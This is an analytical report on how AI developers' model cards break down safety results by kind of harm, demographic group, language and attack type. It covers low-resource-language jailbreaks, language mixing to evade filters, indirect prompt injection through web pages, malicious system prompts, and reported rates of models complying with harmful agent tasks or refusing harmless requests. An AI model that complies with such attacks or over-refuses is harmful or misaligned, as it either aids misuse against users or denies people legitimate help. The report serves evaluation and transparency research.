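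Anthropic also charts conversation results for other areas. They were similar overall to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, but worse for tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Readers can compare different models within the same area, but the company warns against comparing areas, because each has its own grading rules. A score of 84% for child safety and 60% for self-harm doesn't show that the model is safer with one subject than the other.

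For disordered eating, Anthropic replaced the conversation rate with a written review. The reviewers found that the model had become less likely to volunteer calorie figures to people who described binge eating or purging. It still tended to calculate such figures for people who described restricting their food, usually to persuade them to eat more. A single rate for "disordered eating" would have combined the two situations.

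Other parts of the card give neither a breakdown nor an explanation. One test gives a model that operates a computer 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Fable 5.1 refused 85.71% of the tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Anthropic gives no separate rates for the three kinds of task, so a reader can't tell whether the newer model is more willing to help with one kind or with all of them.

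### Changes without a starting point

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports only how much each automated safety score changed from the previous model, Gemini 3 Flash. The changes were −3.9% for text safety, −2.6% for multilingual safety, 0% for safety with images, +8.9% for the tone of refusals and +0.8% for unjustified refusals.

The card doesn't make clear which of these changes are improvements. The −3.9% is presumably a fall in violations, because the card describes the new model as better than the old one on safety. But the card also describes the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make −3.9% a decline in safety. A footnote defines a plus sign as an improvement for tone but doesn't mention safety. The card uses color to separate improvements from regressions, but gives two different color keys. Google's earlier *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model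 Card* supports reading the minus sign as a fall in violations. It reports +0.10% for text safety and adds "non-egregious", a reassurance that makes sense only if the plus sign means more violations.

Even when the sign is clear, a change is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A change of −3.9 points could mean that violations fell from 30% to 26.1%, in which case the model still fails more than a quarter of the time, or from 4% to 0.1%, in which case it almost never fails.

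The format also makes it hard to compare Google's own models. Google measured Gemini 3.1 Pro against Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 3 Flash, so the two sets of changes have no common baseline. A reader can't add up the changes from several cards either, because Google revises its tests and warns that its results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Reporting changes between models has some merit. Readers can easily mistake an absolute failure rate on hard prompts for the rate in everyday use, as OpenAI repeatedly warns. Customers who already use the old model may also care most about whether the new one is worse. But Google could publish both models' rates in a table, which would show the change as well as the starting point.

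Google DeepMind's safety rows separate text from images and include a row for multiple languages, but they don't separate kinds of harm. Hate speech, self-harm advice and dangerous instructions all go into the same score. Outside these rows, Google DeepMind reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety and that its hacking ability remains below the level the company treats as critical, but the card gives no scores for either claim. The company also says its staff checked the responses flagged by the automated tests and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either mistakes by the tests or not egregious, but the card doesn't give a count of either.

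Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a larger model. It runs to more than 90 pages and has separate chapters on several severe risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control of the AI. It also assesses the safeguards against misuse separately for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. The report is thus organized mainly by kind of harm, a division the Flash card barely uses.

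### Breakdowns by people

A safety test can involve people as users of the model, as the subject of a text or as the victims of a harmful request. Anthropic's chat product is for adults only, and its child safety tests cover children as victims. They check, for instance, whether the model would help someone groom or exploit a child, but they don't measure how the model treats a child who is using it.

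OpenAI measures how well its models follow its stricter rules for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. These results are probably the closest that these safety tests come to the intersectional results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, because they are broken down by kind of harm within one age group.

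It doesn't compare teenagers with adults, however, so the scores show whether the model keeps to the rules for teenagers but not whether they get less accurate or less helpful answers than adults do. OpenAI also ran the tests with its protections for teenagers switched on. In real use, those protections depend on OpenAI knowing or correctly predicting that a user is under 18, so the scores leave out any teenager the system mistakes for an adult. Barocas and colleagues described the same weakness in tests of face recognition that use only faces the system has already detected.

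The most familiar test of demographic bias in Anthropic's card is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2021. It covers attributes such as age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. Each question is about two people from different groups. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no evidence, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old.

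Anthropic reports accuracy on both versions and a bias score. A positive bias score means the model's errors lean toward stereotypes, a negative score means they lean away, and zero means no overall lean.

| | Accuracy, answer unknown | Accuracy, answer in the text | Bias, answer unknown | Bias, answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |
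| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |

Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, got essentially every ambiguous question right. A breakdown by group would add almost nothing because there were almost no errors to break down.

In the other half of the test, Mythos 5.1 got about one question in ten wrong even though the text contained the answer. Anthropic explains the negative bias score as a kind of overcaution. The model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. The card doesn't show which groups these errors involved, so they could be spread evenly or mostly concern one category, such as disability or race.

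Large biases in opposite directions can cancel out and give a bias score near zero. If a model scored +8% on questions about age and −10% on an equal number about race, its combined score would be −1%, close to the figure for Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that this happened, but only a breakdown by attribute could rule it out. That breakdown would be easy to produce because BBQ's questions are already sorted by attribute, with categories that combine race with gender and race with socioeconomic status.

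Anthropic turned off extended reasoning for models that allow this and left it on for those that don't, including Mythos 5.1. Part of Mythos 5.1's lead over a model tested without reasoning may therefore come from the reasoning itself. The rise from 84.1% to 89.9% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is a more reliable comparison if both models ran with reasoning on.

Anthropic also measures political bias, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposite sides on 150 topics. Another Claude model judges whether the two responses in each pair are similar in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3% of cases without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and it refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. Anthropic traces the improvement in even-handedness to two of the test's nine types of task: writing humorous stories that argue a position and trying to persuade the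 user of a position. As with illegal substances, it describes the breakdown by task without giving the rates. The overall scores also don't show whether the remaining uneven responses favored one political side.

BBQ and the political test concern what the model writes about people or their opinions. A model could pass both and still give worse medical advice to older users or refuse more requests from people who write in a regional dialect. Mitchell and colleagues proposed reporting performance by group to show this kind of difference. Google DeepMind's card has no results by demographic group, and OpenAI's main model safety section has none apart from its tests for users under 18. These gaps fit Reuel and colleagues' finding that coverage of bias was sparse and declining across a much larger set of developers' reports.

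Comparing groups of users is difficult partly because most chat messages don't reveal the writer's race, gender or income, whereas testers can label faces in photographs, though imperfectly. A developer would have to recruit people who are willing to give that information, or write prompts in which the user mentions it. Recruiting is expensive, and invented users may not write as real ones do. Differences between languages are much easier to study, because testers can see which language a written prompt is in.

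## Results by language

Developers mostly use English when they teach models to refuse harmful requests. Safety training in other languages is rare and covers only a handful that have plenty of training text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

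The order in which a model learns explains much of the problem. It first learns languages and facts from a huge body of text, then learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples. If nearly all of those examples are in English, the model can refuse a request in Zulu only by carrying over what it learned in English. This works best for languages with a lot of training text, because the model is more likely to treat a request in one of them like the same request in English. A model that can barely process Zulu can't give much dangerous help in it. The risk is greatest when the model can process Zulu well enough to answer a request but doesn't connect it with the English requests it learned to refuse.

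Adding safety examples in the weaker language may not be enough. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues reported in *The Language Barrier* (2024) that such training helped much less in languages with little available text, and they traced the problem to pretraining.

An early demonstration came in October 2023, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 gave harmful help with less than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. It helped with 79% of them in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Translating the requests into widely used languages worked much less often. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so these rates don't measure the safety of current models, but they show how much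 one model's safety can differ between languages.

Later tests suggest the gap has not closed everywhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five categories of harm, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

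### The rows in Anthropic's February card

Anthropic published safety results by language in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. It sent the models single requests in seven languages, including Hindi, which it had just added. The table below shows the harmless-response rates converted to failure rates, along with over-refusal rates for the two Opus models.

| | Harmful response, Opus 4.6 | Harmful response, Opus 4.5 | Harmful response, Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful response, Haiku 4.5 | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal, Opus 4.5 |
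|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.52% | 1.40% | 1.00% | 0.37% | 0.22% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 0.18% | 1.81% | 1.21% | 1.09% | 1.35% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.18% | 1.54% | 1.00% | 0.54% | 0.59% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 0.17% | 2.08% | 1.61% | 1.06% | 1.49% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.36% | 2.91% | 1.64% | 0.82% | 0.92% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.34% | 2.66% | 1.61% | 0.56% | 0.79% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.41% | 1.96% | 1.05% | 0.35% | 0.46% |
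| All seven | 0.36% | 0.31% | 2.05% | 1.30% | 0.68% | 0.83% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fit the common assumption that models are safest in English. Neither did better in any other language, though Haiku did equally well in French, and Sonnet failed about twice as often in Korean as in English. English was the worst language for both Opus models. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, gave harmful responses nearly seven times as often in English as in Arabic.

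Anthropic described both Opus models as near-perfect in every language, with minimal differences. That is fair in percentage points, since even the worst of these rates is below 1%. The table by language omits margins of error. The pooled rate for Opus 4.6 has a margin of ±0.05 points, and a single language, with a seventh of the data, would have a margin of very roughly ±0.13. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between English and Arabic, though it could easily explain the one between French and Hindi.

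Opus 4.6 was least likely to give a harmful response in Arabic, but the over-refusal columns show that it was also about three times as likely to refuse a harmless question in Arabic as in English. The pattern in Hindi is much the same. Anthropic concluded that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages. If so, some of the extra safety in Arabic came from caution that also gave Arabic speakers worse service. The pooled 0.68% does not show this difference between languages.

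Grading errors are another possible explanation. An AI model graded the responses, and if it mistook some Arabic answers for refusals, it would have counted both fewer harmful responses and more over-refusals. Only people who read Arabic could tell the two explanations apart by checking the responses.

The February card also had a much larger and supposedly harder test, which Anthropic ran only in English. It had 140,000 computer-generated prompts, compared with about 6,000 handwritten ones in the standard test. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the harmless prompts in the harder test and 0.68% in the standard one. Anthropic thought the rate was lower probably because the harder test left out other languages and had no questions about high-yield explosives, a subject on which the model was especially cautious.

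### When the table stopped

The late May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 no longer includes the table. It covers the same seven languages but reports only one rate for all of them, 97.98% harmless responses without a system prompt. Anthropic explained that it had reorganized its results by subject and begun reporting the model with and without the claude.ai system prompt, but it gave no reason for dropping the separate results for each language. The cards for Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September follow the same format. Their separate results for child safety and self-harm also pool the languages.

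The new split by product is useful because the system prompt makes a large difference to the results. But Anthropic could have kept the split by language as well, since it already had the labels and the February table took up only seven columns.

The table may have been dropped because results varied little between languages. In April, Anthropic released the card for an intermediate model, Claude Mythos Preview, and *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, again reports minimal differences between the seven languages. A company could reasonably leave out seven nearly identical numbers.

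But this reasoning is weaker now because Anthropic replaced the grader, Claude Sonnet 4, with the newer Opus 4.6 in May. The old grader tended to give extreme scores and could rate moderate violations as harmless, while the new one catches more of them. The February results are therefore weak evidence of whether moderate violations were equally common in each language.

Failure rates have also risen, from 0.36% of requests for Opus 4.6 in February to 5.33% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt in September. Some of that rise comes from stricter grading and new prompts. With higher overall rates, the differences between languages can also be much larger.

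### How one language disappears into seven

Suppose a model gives harmless responses 99% of the time in six languages and 80% of the time in the seventh. If each language has the same number of prompts, the average is

(6 × 99% + 80%) / 7 = 96.3%

A model that scored 96.3% in every language would have the same average, but it would respond harmfully to one in 27 requests in the seventh language instead of one in five.

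The published rate for Claude Opus 5 is 96.34%. This figure could equally come from similar results in all seven languages or from good results in six and a poor result in one. There is no evidence that Opus 5 does poorly in one language, and the February results make that rather unlikely.

The average does set a limit on how bad the worst language can be. With seven equally weighted languages, the failure rates must add up to seven times the overall rate, so no single language can exceed that total. The weights really were equal in February: for all four models, the plain average of the seven rates matches the published total. If Anthropic has kept them equal, the limits are:

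| | Overall failure rate | Highest possible rate in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 0.36% | 2.5% |
| Fable 5.1, September, no system prompt | 5.33% | 37.3% |
| Fable 5.1, September, on claude.ai | 0.47% | 3.3% |

Fable 5.1 could reach the highest possible rate in one language only if it never failed in the other six, which is very unlikely. If it failed 3% of the time in those six, it would fail about 19% of the time in the seventh.

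The missing table matters fairly little to people who use claude.ai, at least on this test and in these seven languages. A business that builds its own product on the model without a comparable system prompt has much more reason to want it. Anthropic published the results for each language in February, when they were least needed because the overall rate alone was enough to rule out a serious problem in any of the seven.

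An overall rate has also already hidden a large difference in one kind of harm. *Section 8* reports that Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. The overall harmless rate fell by only 1.4 points, from 99.27% to 97.84%.

An ordinary user needs the rate for the language they write in, rather than an equal average of seven languages. An attacker can choose any language, so the relevant rate for deliberate misuse is closer to the worst one. It can be even higher if the attacker tries several languages, as in the 2023 test of GPT-4.

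### Google's single row, and tests of ability

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash lists its multilingual result in a separate row. On an automated test "across multiple languages", the result changed by −2.6% from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with −3.9% on the general text test. The minus signs probably mean fewer violations, in which case the model improved less on the multilingual test than on the general one.

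Without the starting rates, readers can't tell whether that is a problem for people who use the model in languages other than English. Google DeepMind doesn't name the languages either, so a customer in Jakarta can't tell whether the test included Indonesian. Still, readers can see from the separate row that the two changes differ, which they can't do with Anthropic's pooled rate.

Anthropic's recent cards cover more languages in their ability tests, but these results are averages too. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on GMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten languages of India. The July card for Opus 5 adds INCLUDE, which draws on regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages.

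Averages over so many languages hide even more. In a test with 42 equally weighted languages, a language that scores 42 points below all the others lowers the average by only one point. Anthropic notes in the September card that the model's output quality varies by language. GMMLU includes Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, for which developers have little text, and a model could average 94% while doing fairly poorly in all three.

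The difference in language coverage between capability and safety tests is more worrying than the averaging. Anthropic tests its models' knowledge in Yoruba, but its standard set of harmful requests includes no African language except Arabic. In 2023, GPT-4's weakness in languages like Zulu limited how useful its harmful answers could be. As models get better at these languages, that limit weakens, and it becomes more important to test whether models refuse harmful requests in them.

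### Tests for weapons and hacking

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in July 2026 because public tests for the most serious risks are especially concentrated in English. The brief covers weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The refusal rate is secondary for these risks because testers mainly want to know the *uplift*, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than without it.

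Uplift depends on language. Some technical knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English, so an English test may understate what a model can supply. Uplift should also be measured against what someone could find by searching the web in their own language. If little is available there, the same answer from a model may help them more than it would help an English speaker. Local conditions also affect uplift. The Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could be of real help to an attacker.

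The brief also lists attacks that a table with one row per language would miss. An attacker can mix languages in a prompt, or write a language in a different script, to get past filters that look for familiar patterns. They can also hide commands in a foreign-language web page that an AI agent will read. Many people routinely type Hindi in Latin letters, but a test set written in the standard Hindi script is weak evidence of how a model handles such text.

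The Frontier Model Forum recommends that results be reported by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by kind of harm, by the method testers used to draw out the behavior, and by how much the raters disagreed, "rather than collapsed into a single aggregate score". This closely resembles what Mitchell and colleagues asked for in the model card proposal. The Forum is an industry body, and two months after it made this recommendation, one of its members, Anthropic, published a single rate for seven languages.

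However, the brief never clearly says that these results should be public. It recommends openness about methods and "aggregate results" while keeping sensitive test items private. A developer could give the full breakdown to its own staff or a government institute, publish one number, and plausibly claim to have followed the advice. The brief is also about weapons and hacking, where details of a weakness could help attackers, but that concern is much weaker for a test of ordinary harmful requests in Korean.

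### Translation, graders and the choice of languages

The easiest way to test another language is to translate the English prompts. Each language then gets the same requests, which makes results easy to compare, but the translations can sound unnatural or shift in meaning. A model may refuse a stilted Hindi prompt but answer the version a native speaker would write, or the reverse. Translation could also explain some of Opus 4.6's poor result in English, if the original prompts contained subtleties that the translations lost.

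Translated tests also miss harms that have no English equivalent. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they succeeded more than 1,000 times and found culture-specific blind spots. Translating a list of American stereotypes into Thai would probably have revealed few of these blind spots. The Forum therefore favors prompts that native speakers write from scratch. But each language then has a different test, so a gap between two languages may only mean that one set of prompts was harder.

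Few people have both the expertise and the fluency to write weapons tests in other languages. Using translators or online translation services could expose dangerous details in the prompts, and export-control law can restrict who may see them. The questions are also more likely to overlap with the model's training data, because most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones that may be in that data.

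Grading is harder in some languages than in others. In the joint exercise led by Singapore, AI graders and human experts disagreed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in both English and Telugu, and the grader catches 90% of them in English but only 60% in Telugu. The measured rates will be 4.5% in English and 3% in Telugu, so the model will look safer in Telugu. A published table with this error could be worse than no table, because it would falsely reassure Telugu speakers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking AI graders separately for each language before relying on them.

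This is a good reason to publish the grader's accuracy next to each rate. Publishing only the average would leave the same errors in the result and give readers no way to find them.

Finally, most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. AILuminate, a public safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, with plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Anthropic's seven languages include several scripts and language families but leave out Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. Most of the seven also have a great deal of text available, and refusals are most likely to carry over from English to such languages. Even a full set of good results for these seven would therefore be weak evidence about Telugu or Zulu.

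Since nobody can test every language thoroughly, the Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum safety standard for languages with little available text. It would choose the priority languages partly by number of speakers and by where attackers are active. It recommends broader coverage for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use a language that almost no ordinary customer writes in.

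According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, some developers recognized the need to strengthen models' abilities across languages and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures. Developing these tests would be progress, but a developer could do so and still publish one average for all the languages.

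## Results by type of attack

Someone who wants harmful help from a model can choose how to ask for it as well as which language to use. They may simply ask, try a jailbreak, or plant commands in a web page and wait for another person's AI agent to read them. Models resist some of these approaches much better than others. Developers divide their results in five main ways:

- Some tests use plain harmful requests and others add a jailbreak. The first kind measures what happens when people just ask, and the second what happens when they make an effort to get around a refusal.
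- The attacker can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack set is a list of prompts written in advance, which shows whether known attacks still work. An adaptive attacker adjusts to the model's replies, as a determined person would.
- Developers train models to resist attacks, and a held-out attacker is one whose attacks they kept out of that training. Results against it are much better evidence about new attacks.
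- In a direct prompt injection the user is the attacker. In an indirect one the user is usually the victim.
- The surface is the kind of work in which the attack takes place, such as coding, browsing the web or operating a computer through its screen. A customer needs the rate for the surface they plan to use.

A single test falls under all five divisions. For example, a test might use a fixed set of held-out indirect prompt injections against a model browsing the web.

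### Plain requests and jailbreaks

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) already treated plain requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections separately. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, puts them in one short table. The model can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. The rates below are the share of harmful requests it went along with or, in the last row, the share of prompt injections that succeeded.

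| | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in chat | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a "user jailbreak" | 1% | 2% |
| The same, with a "system jailbreak" | 0% | 0% |
| Plain requests to carry out harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | 30% | – |
| Prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 33% | – |

Jailbreaks made almost no difference in chat, where Grok refused nearly all requests for harmful text. Grok complied far more often when it had tools and a task to carry out. On AgentHarm, a public test that includes fraud, cybercrime and harassment, it complied with three in ten harmful tasks, even though xAI ran the test without jailbreaks. The five single-agent rates average about 13%, but none of them is close to that figure.

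xAI comments that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, which is true of a 70% refusal rate. It doesn't discuss the 33% for prompt injection. The table also has no agent results for the version with several agents, so a customer who wants that version is missing the two tests on which the single agent did worst.

A reported rate of zero can include some failures, because xAI rounds to the nearest percentage point. Its set of plain requests has several thousand prompts, and in a set of 3,000, as many as 14 failures would round to zero. xAI also gives no confidence intervals.

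Another table in the same card shows much worse results for attacks through the system prompt. An automated audit put Grok 4.20 in detailed scenarios meant to draw out bad behavior, and the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of the agent scenarios. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate was 32%, twice the 16% for the older Grok 4. xAI thinks this is a side effect of the new model following system prompts better. The 0% in the first table and the 32% here don't contradict each other, because the two tests differ in many ways, but a reader who saw only the first table would probably conclude that a malicious system prompt was no threat.

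Jailbreaks may also have had little effect on Grok because xAI used a set of templates that fit in one message. Plushcap summarizes a half-hour test of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, with a tool called Promptfoo. The model produced disallowed content for 4.3% of plain requests, 61.0% of attacks in a single message and 78.5% of attacks spread over several. Those rates are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models, but a card that reported only single-message tests would miss the 17.5-point difference between the two kinds of attack.

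Anthropic tests how its coding agent, Claude Code, handles plain requests by running 61 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate, security-related prompts ten times each. The test includes no jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the models resist them. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the legitimate ones.

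### Fixed, adaptive and held-out attackers

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "static" jailbreak test, which uses a fixed set of prompts. The test covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate. Attacker models wrote the prompts. One of them was GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training.

OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker to test whether the model's resistance carries over to attacks it hadn't seen in training. This is a good design, but OpenAI doesn't give a separate rate for the held-out half in its discussion of the results.

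The combined refusal rates, 91.5% for cybersecurity and 97.3% for high-risk biology, limit how often Astra could have failed against the unfamiliar attacker. Half of the prompts came from familiar attackers and half were held out, so each combined rate is the average of the two halves. If Astra did equally well on both halves in cybersecurity, it failed to refuse 8.5% of the held-out prompts. If it refused every familiar prompt, it failed to refuse 17% of the held-out ones. Its actual failure rate was between these figures, assuming that it did no worse on the familiar prompts. The same calculation for biology gives a range of 2.7% to 5.4%. Either biology figure would be fairly reassuring. The top of the cybersecurity range would mean that about one unfamiliar attack in six got through the model's own refusals.

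Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that also combined seen and held-out attacks. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action and blocks risky ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization in the UK, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had worked. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it with a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On this set, the new check caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

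Anthropic gives miss rates only for the two sets combined, 12% before and 7% after. Combining them probably hides little here. If the old check also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one should miss half of those plus 2% of the other 88%, or about 8% in total.

OpenAI's multi-turn test is stronger evidence about new attacks than its static one. The attackers adapt their approach to the model's replies. OpenAI kept all of them out of training and describes them as quite different from the attackers it trained against. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, using a measure that requires it to withstand every attempt an attacker makes. Both tests leave out OpenAI's safeguards.

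Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model can learn to resist old attacks and still fall for new ones. That is a reason to add adaptive tests while keeping fixed ones, which make models easier to compare by giving them all the same prompts and also catch old weaknesses that come back. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed test that included that jailbreak would have revealed the problem before release.

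The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Breaking down results by kind of harm adds almost nothing when a model fails almost every time in every domain, but much more when it resists some kinds far better than others, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with cybersecurity and biology.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore has good reason to assess resistance to jailbreaks separately for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. It first explains how Google judges a jailbreak's severity, which matters because a jailbreak that yields a vague answer is less dangerous than one that yields a working plan. It also has separate "coverage" tests, which presumably check whether the safeguards apply to the right requests. These tests include radiological and nuclear weapons, but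 the headings on jailbreaks name neither.

Outside testers publish similar breakdowns. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, with separate tests for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test. Each test includes both single-message and multi-message attacks, and the headline rates combine the two.

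### Tests that developers drop

Astra also did very well against prompt injection in OpenAI's own tests. The share of indirect injections it resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

OpenAI stopped running two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show differences between them.

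High scores on these tests were weak evidence. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.2 card that its connector and function-calling tests were portions of its training data, so they didn't measure how the model would cope with new attacks. The replacement may have a milder form of the same problem, because OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red for its internal injection tests. OpenAI mentions held-out attackers in its account of the jailbreak tests but not in its account of the injection tests.

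When a developer drops a test, even for good reason, readers can no longer follow results over time. They can't work out how much resistance to injection improved between the GPT-5.2 card and the Astra card, because the two cards don't share a test. An intermediate card that includes both the old test and the new one can help, but a two-point gain on one test can't simply be added to a three-point gain on another.

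Dropping saturated tests also skews the remaining results, because developers keep the tests that models still fail and replace the ones they pass. Published failure rates can therefore stay level for years, or rise, while the models improve. Dropping a test can also make a model look safer than it is, because nobody will notice if the model loses its resistance to the old attack. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check for this. Cards could include a line for each retired test without getting much longer.

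A test can also disappear without being saturated. Anthropic's June 2026 card has a section on a live bug bounty across surfaces, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. The September card has no such section, though an open contest is arguably closer to real attacks than a fixed list of scenarios.

Anthropic handled another change much better. When Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for the coding test, Anthropic ran the same models against both attackers, published both sets of results in the September card, and said it would rely mainly on the new one from then on.

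### Prompt injection by surface

The September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and gives separate prompt injection results for coding, computer use and browsing. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's safeguards against these attacks. All the models had extended reasoning switched on.

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
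| Coding, newer attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Sonnet 5 did best in coding and browsing but did far worse than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in computer use.

In the two coding rows, Opus 5 was second best against the older attacker and worst against the newer one, which succeeded 34 times as often. Both rows used the same model and the same 40 scenarios. If Anthropic had switched to the newer attacker without reporting results for both, a reader comparing two cards might well have thought that Opus 5's resistance to attacks had dropped sharply.

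Comparisons between surfaces are much less reliable, because both the attackers and the tasks differ. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practiced on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well. For browsing, it used 110 scenarios with attacks that testers had first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between 56.87% in coding and 0.07% in computer use may therefore come mostly from a stronger attacker. On Gray Swan's own benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use.

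The order has also reversed over time. SuperAlign quotes earlier results from Anthropic's tests with Shade, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker never succeeded in coding, even with 200 attempts, while its success rate in computer use reached 78.6%. A few months later, a better attacker succeeded in most of its coding attempts against three of the four models in the table, so the earlier result did not show that prompt injection in coding was solved.

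The coding results for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a classifier looks for requests about hacking and passes them to that model. Against the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% on the requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

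So a safeguard against help with hacking made another danger worse. The 56.87% is still a fair description of the combined system under those test conditions, but it is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 alone. The zero is also hard to interpret, because the classifier didn't select requests at random. It may have passed the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the ones that were easier to resist.

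Anthropic also has probes that inspect what the model reads for signs of an injection. With the probes on, the newer attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 12.80%, the lowest of the four models, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In browsing, Anthropic's full set of protections stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. In computer use, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.07% (two of 2,800 attempts) with or without the probes.

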